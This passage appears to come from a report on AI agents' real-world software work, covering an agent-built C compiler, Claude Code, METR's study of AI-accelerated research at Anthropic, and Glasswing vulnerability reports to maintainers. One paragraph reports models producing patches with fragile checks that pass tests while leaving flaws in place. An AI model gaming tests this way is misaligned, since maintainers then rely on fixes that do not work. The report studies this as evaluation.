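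The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own time, most of which went into tests and the agents' working environment. Late in the project, when the agents kept breaking old features, Carlini added continuous integration and stricter checks. Compiling Linux was harder to divide among the agents, because all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini therefore had most of Linux's files compiled with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the agent recompiled some of the selected files with GCC to narrow down the cause. Each agent could then work on a different bug. This method needs a finished compiler to compare against. The agents in MirrorCode similarly had a working copy of the program they were rebuilding.

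Carlini also assigned some agents work that benchmarks rarely score. One merged duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. Another maintained the documentation, and a third criticised the design and restructured the program. The code still fell well short of an expert's, so missing instructions do not fully explain the gap.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and is outside Anthropic, reviewed the code. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Lattner calls it "a competent textbook implementation", comparable to the work of a strong undergraduate team. This is a favourable verdict, but code of that standard is far from a compiler that people would rely on.

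By this report's definition, the compiler is a very large proof of concept, and Carlini agrees that it can't yet replace a real one. Carlini planned to let Claude continue improving it, but there seems to be no later published account of anyone maintaining it or using it for regular work. The model that wrote it is several generations old. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but not one that could compile any large real project, so a current model would probably get further.

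### Claude Code

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a better example of agent-written software in production. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude now writes roughly 90% of the program's code, and that nobody on the team has a complete picture of it. Many developers use Claude Code every day, so agents can evidently write most of a product that a company releases and maintains.

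The 90% is a share of the code, so people may still do most of the planning and decide what to release. The team also reviews the code heavily. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, presumably with automated reviewers, and one reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. Agents in most benchmarks get no such feedback. Claude Code's team knows the model unusually well and has strong reasons to make this project succeed, so other companies may not get the same results.

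### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A company can merge a lot of agent-written code without making progress any faster. The most detailed outside study of this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

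METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

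The doubling is an estimate of how fast the models improved, not of how good Anthropic's code is. A training program full of duplicated functions could still produce a better model with higher benchmark scores.

Doubling the rate of progress takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains this with a simple model. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to arrive roughly two to three times as fast. Finding them requires both researchers' work and experiments, so Cotra assumes that

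rate of discovery is proportional to √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments).

Researchers then have to get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner. By this model, working ten times as fast only doubles the result. In a personal analysis that some colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa, also of METR, similarly argues that an increase in merged code does not mean an equal increase in progress.

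Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure, but both numbers are uncertain. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. In METR's first randomised trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

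METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free model usage. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main conclusion. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was on the low side. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. Anthropic's safety policy has a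 threshold at a doubling, which gives the company a reason to be cautious about reporting one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Maintainers who receive agents' reports

Open-source maintainers have no product to sell, but they have to deal with whatever agents send them. Much of their recent testimony concerns security flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

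Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. By early November he had received 45 vulnerability reports through Glasswing, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the status of 34 of them: Stenberg had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had nine left to assess. An earlier batch of five findings had contained one real vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false alarms.

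Some projects ban all AI contributions. If curl had refused AI-generated security reports, Stenberg would have avoided 19 mistaken ones but might not have learned of the six real flaws.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Others asked to receive everything in bulk, and Anthropic sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports.

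Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that AI-generated reports have gone from "mostly slop" to high quality. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but its evidence comes from people who receive the reports. Anthropic links to Stenberg's July 2025 complaint and a recent message on a Linux kernel mailing list. Stenberg's newer results suggest that the improvement is uneven.

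### Reported and fixed vulnerabilities

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, analysed it in September and November. The September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

| Status in the ledger | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
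|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 191 | 193 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Total | 2,736 | 7,349 |

In about two months, the number of open reports grew by 2,770 and the number of fixes by 15. Of the 5,083 distinct findings that had reached maintainers and that Anthropic had not withdrawn, 217 (4.3%) were marked fixed. Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure", partly because 217 is only 0.6% of Anthropic's 37,966 total findings, but that total includes flaws that maintainers couldn't fix because nobody had reported them.

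Even that figure is probably too low, because Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches. In September, Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, more than twice as many as the ledger. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes.

At least 57% of the open reports are also recent, having entered the ledger after early September, and projects normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. The older reports are harder to explain. According to eWeek, serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average in May, so most of the reports open in September should have been fixed by November. Either the average covers only flaws that were fixed, or many fixes are missing from the ledger.

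VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because the ledger contains far more duplicates and withdrawals than fixes. But a duplicate is usually a real flaw that someone else reported first. Withdrawn findings made up 5.7% of the ledger in November and 9.0% in September. Anthropic's claimed rates imply error rates of 5.8% and 8.6%, so the company may be counting withdrawals as mistakes and duplicates as real flaws.

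### Human capacity and the quality of AI work

Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people. By early October, it had found more than 29,000 possible vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic because it makes the model, but VulnCheck's figures also support it, since about four-fifths of all findings had not even reached the ledger by November.

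Organisations with their own security staff have released many more fixes. Devtake reports that Mozilla's Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. That is more fixes than the ledger lists for all projects after seven months. In its May update on Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that a release from Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

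These successes suggest that staffing matters a great deal. But they are more evidence about finding flaws than about repairing them, because people may have written the patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May figures and objected that Anthropic had asked the public to trust it without releasing the details.

Human capacity is scarce partly because people have to check the AI's work before relying on it. In September, Garrity compared severity ratings for the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. When nearly all of Claude's ratings are that high, a maintainer with too many reports can't use them to decide which to read first.

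Agents' repairs need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six real vulnerabilities. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behaviour. The success rate was low, even though in some runs the models could revise their patches using feedback from a validator. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code paths, or added fragile checks that passed the tests but left the cause in place. The six flaws were unusually complex, and the models are no longer the newest. Mierczuk and colleagues work for 1Password, a security company. They warn that automated repair currently does more harm than good, but six cases are too few to support that conclusion.

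A rough calculation shows how much better AI work could reduce the backlog. Suppose a maintainer needs one hour to check a report, four hours to write a fix for a real flaw, and one hour to review a reliable patch if the report comes with one. These times are invented. The share of real flaws is either Anthropic's claimed rate or the rate among the 25 reports that Stenberg had decided. For 100 reports, the work would be:

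| Share of reports that are real | Checking | Writing fixes | Total | Total with reliable patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (Anthropic) | 100 hours | 376 hours | 476 hours | 194 hours |
| 24% (curl) | 100 hours | 96 hours | 196 hours | 124 hours |

At Anthropic's rate, mistaken reports take only six hours, and reliable patches would remove 59% of the work. At curl's rate, mistaken reports take 76 hours, or 39% of the total, and reliable patches would save slightly less than that.
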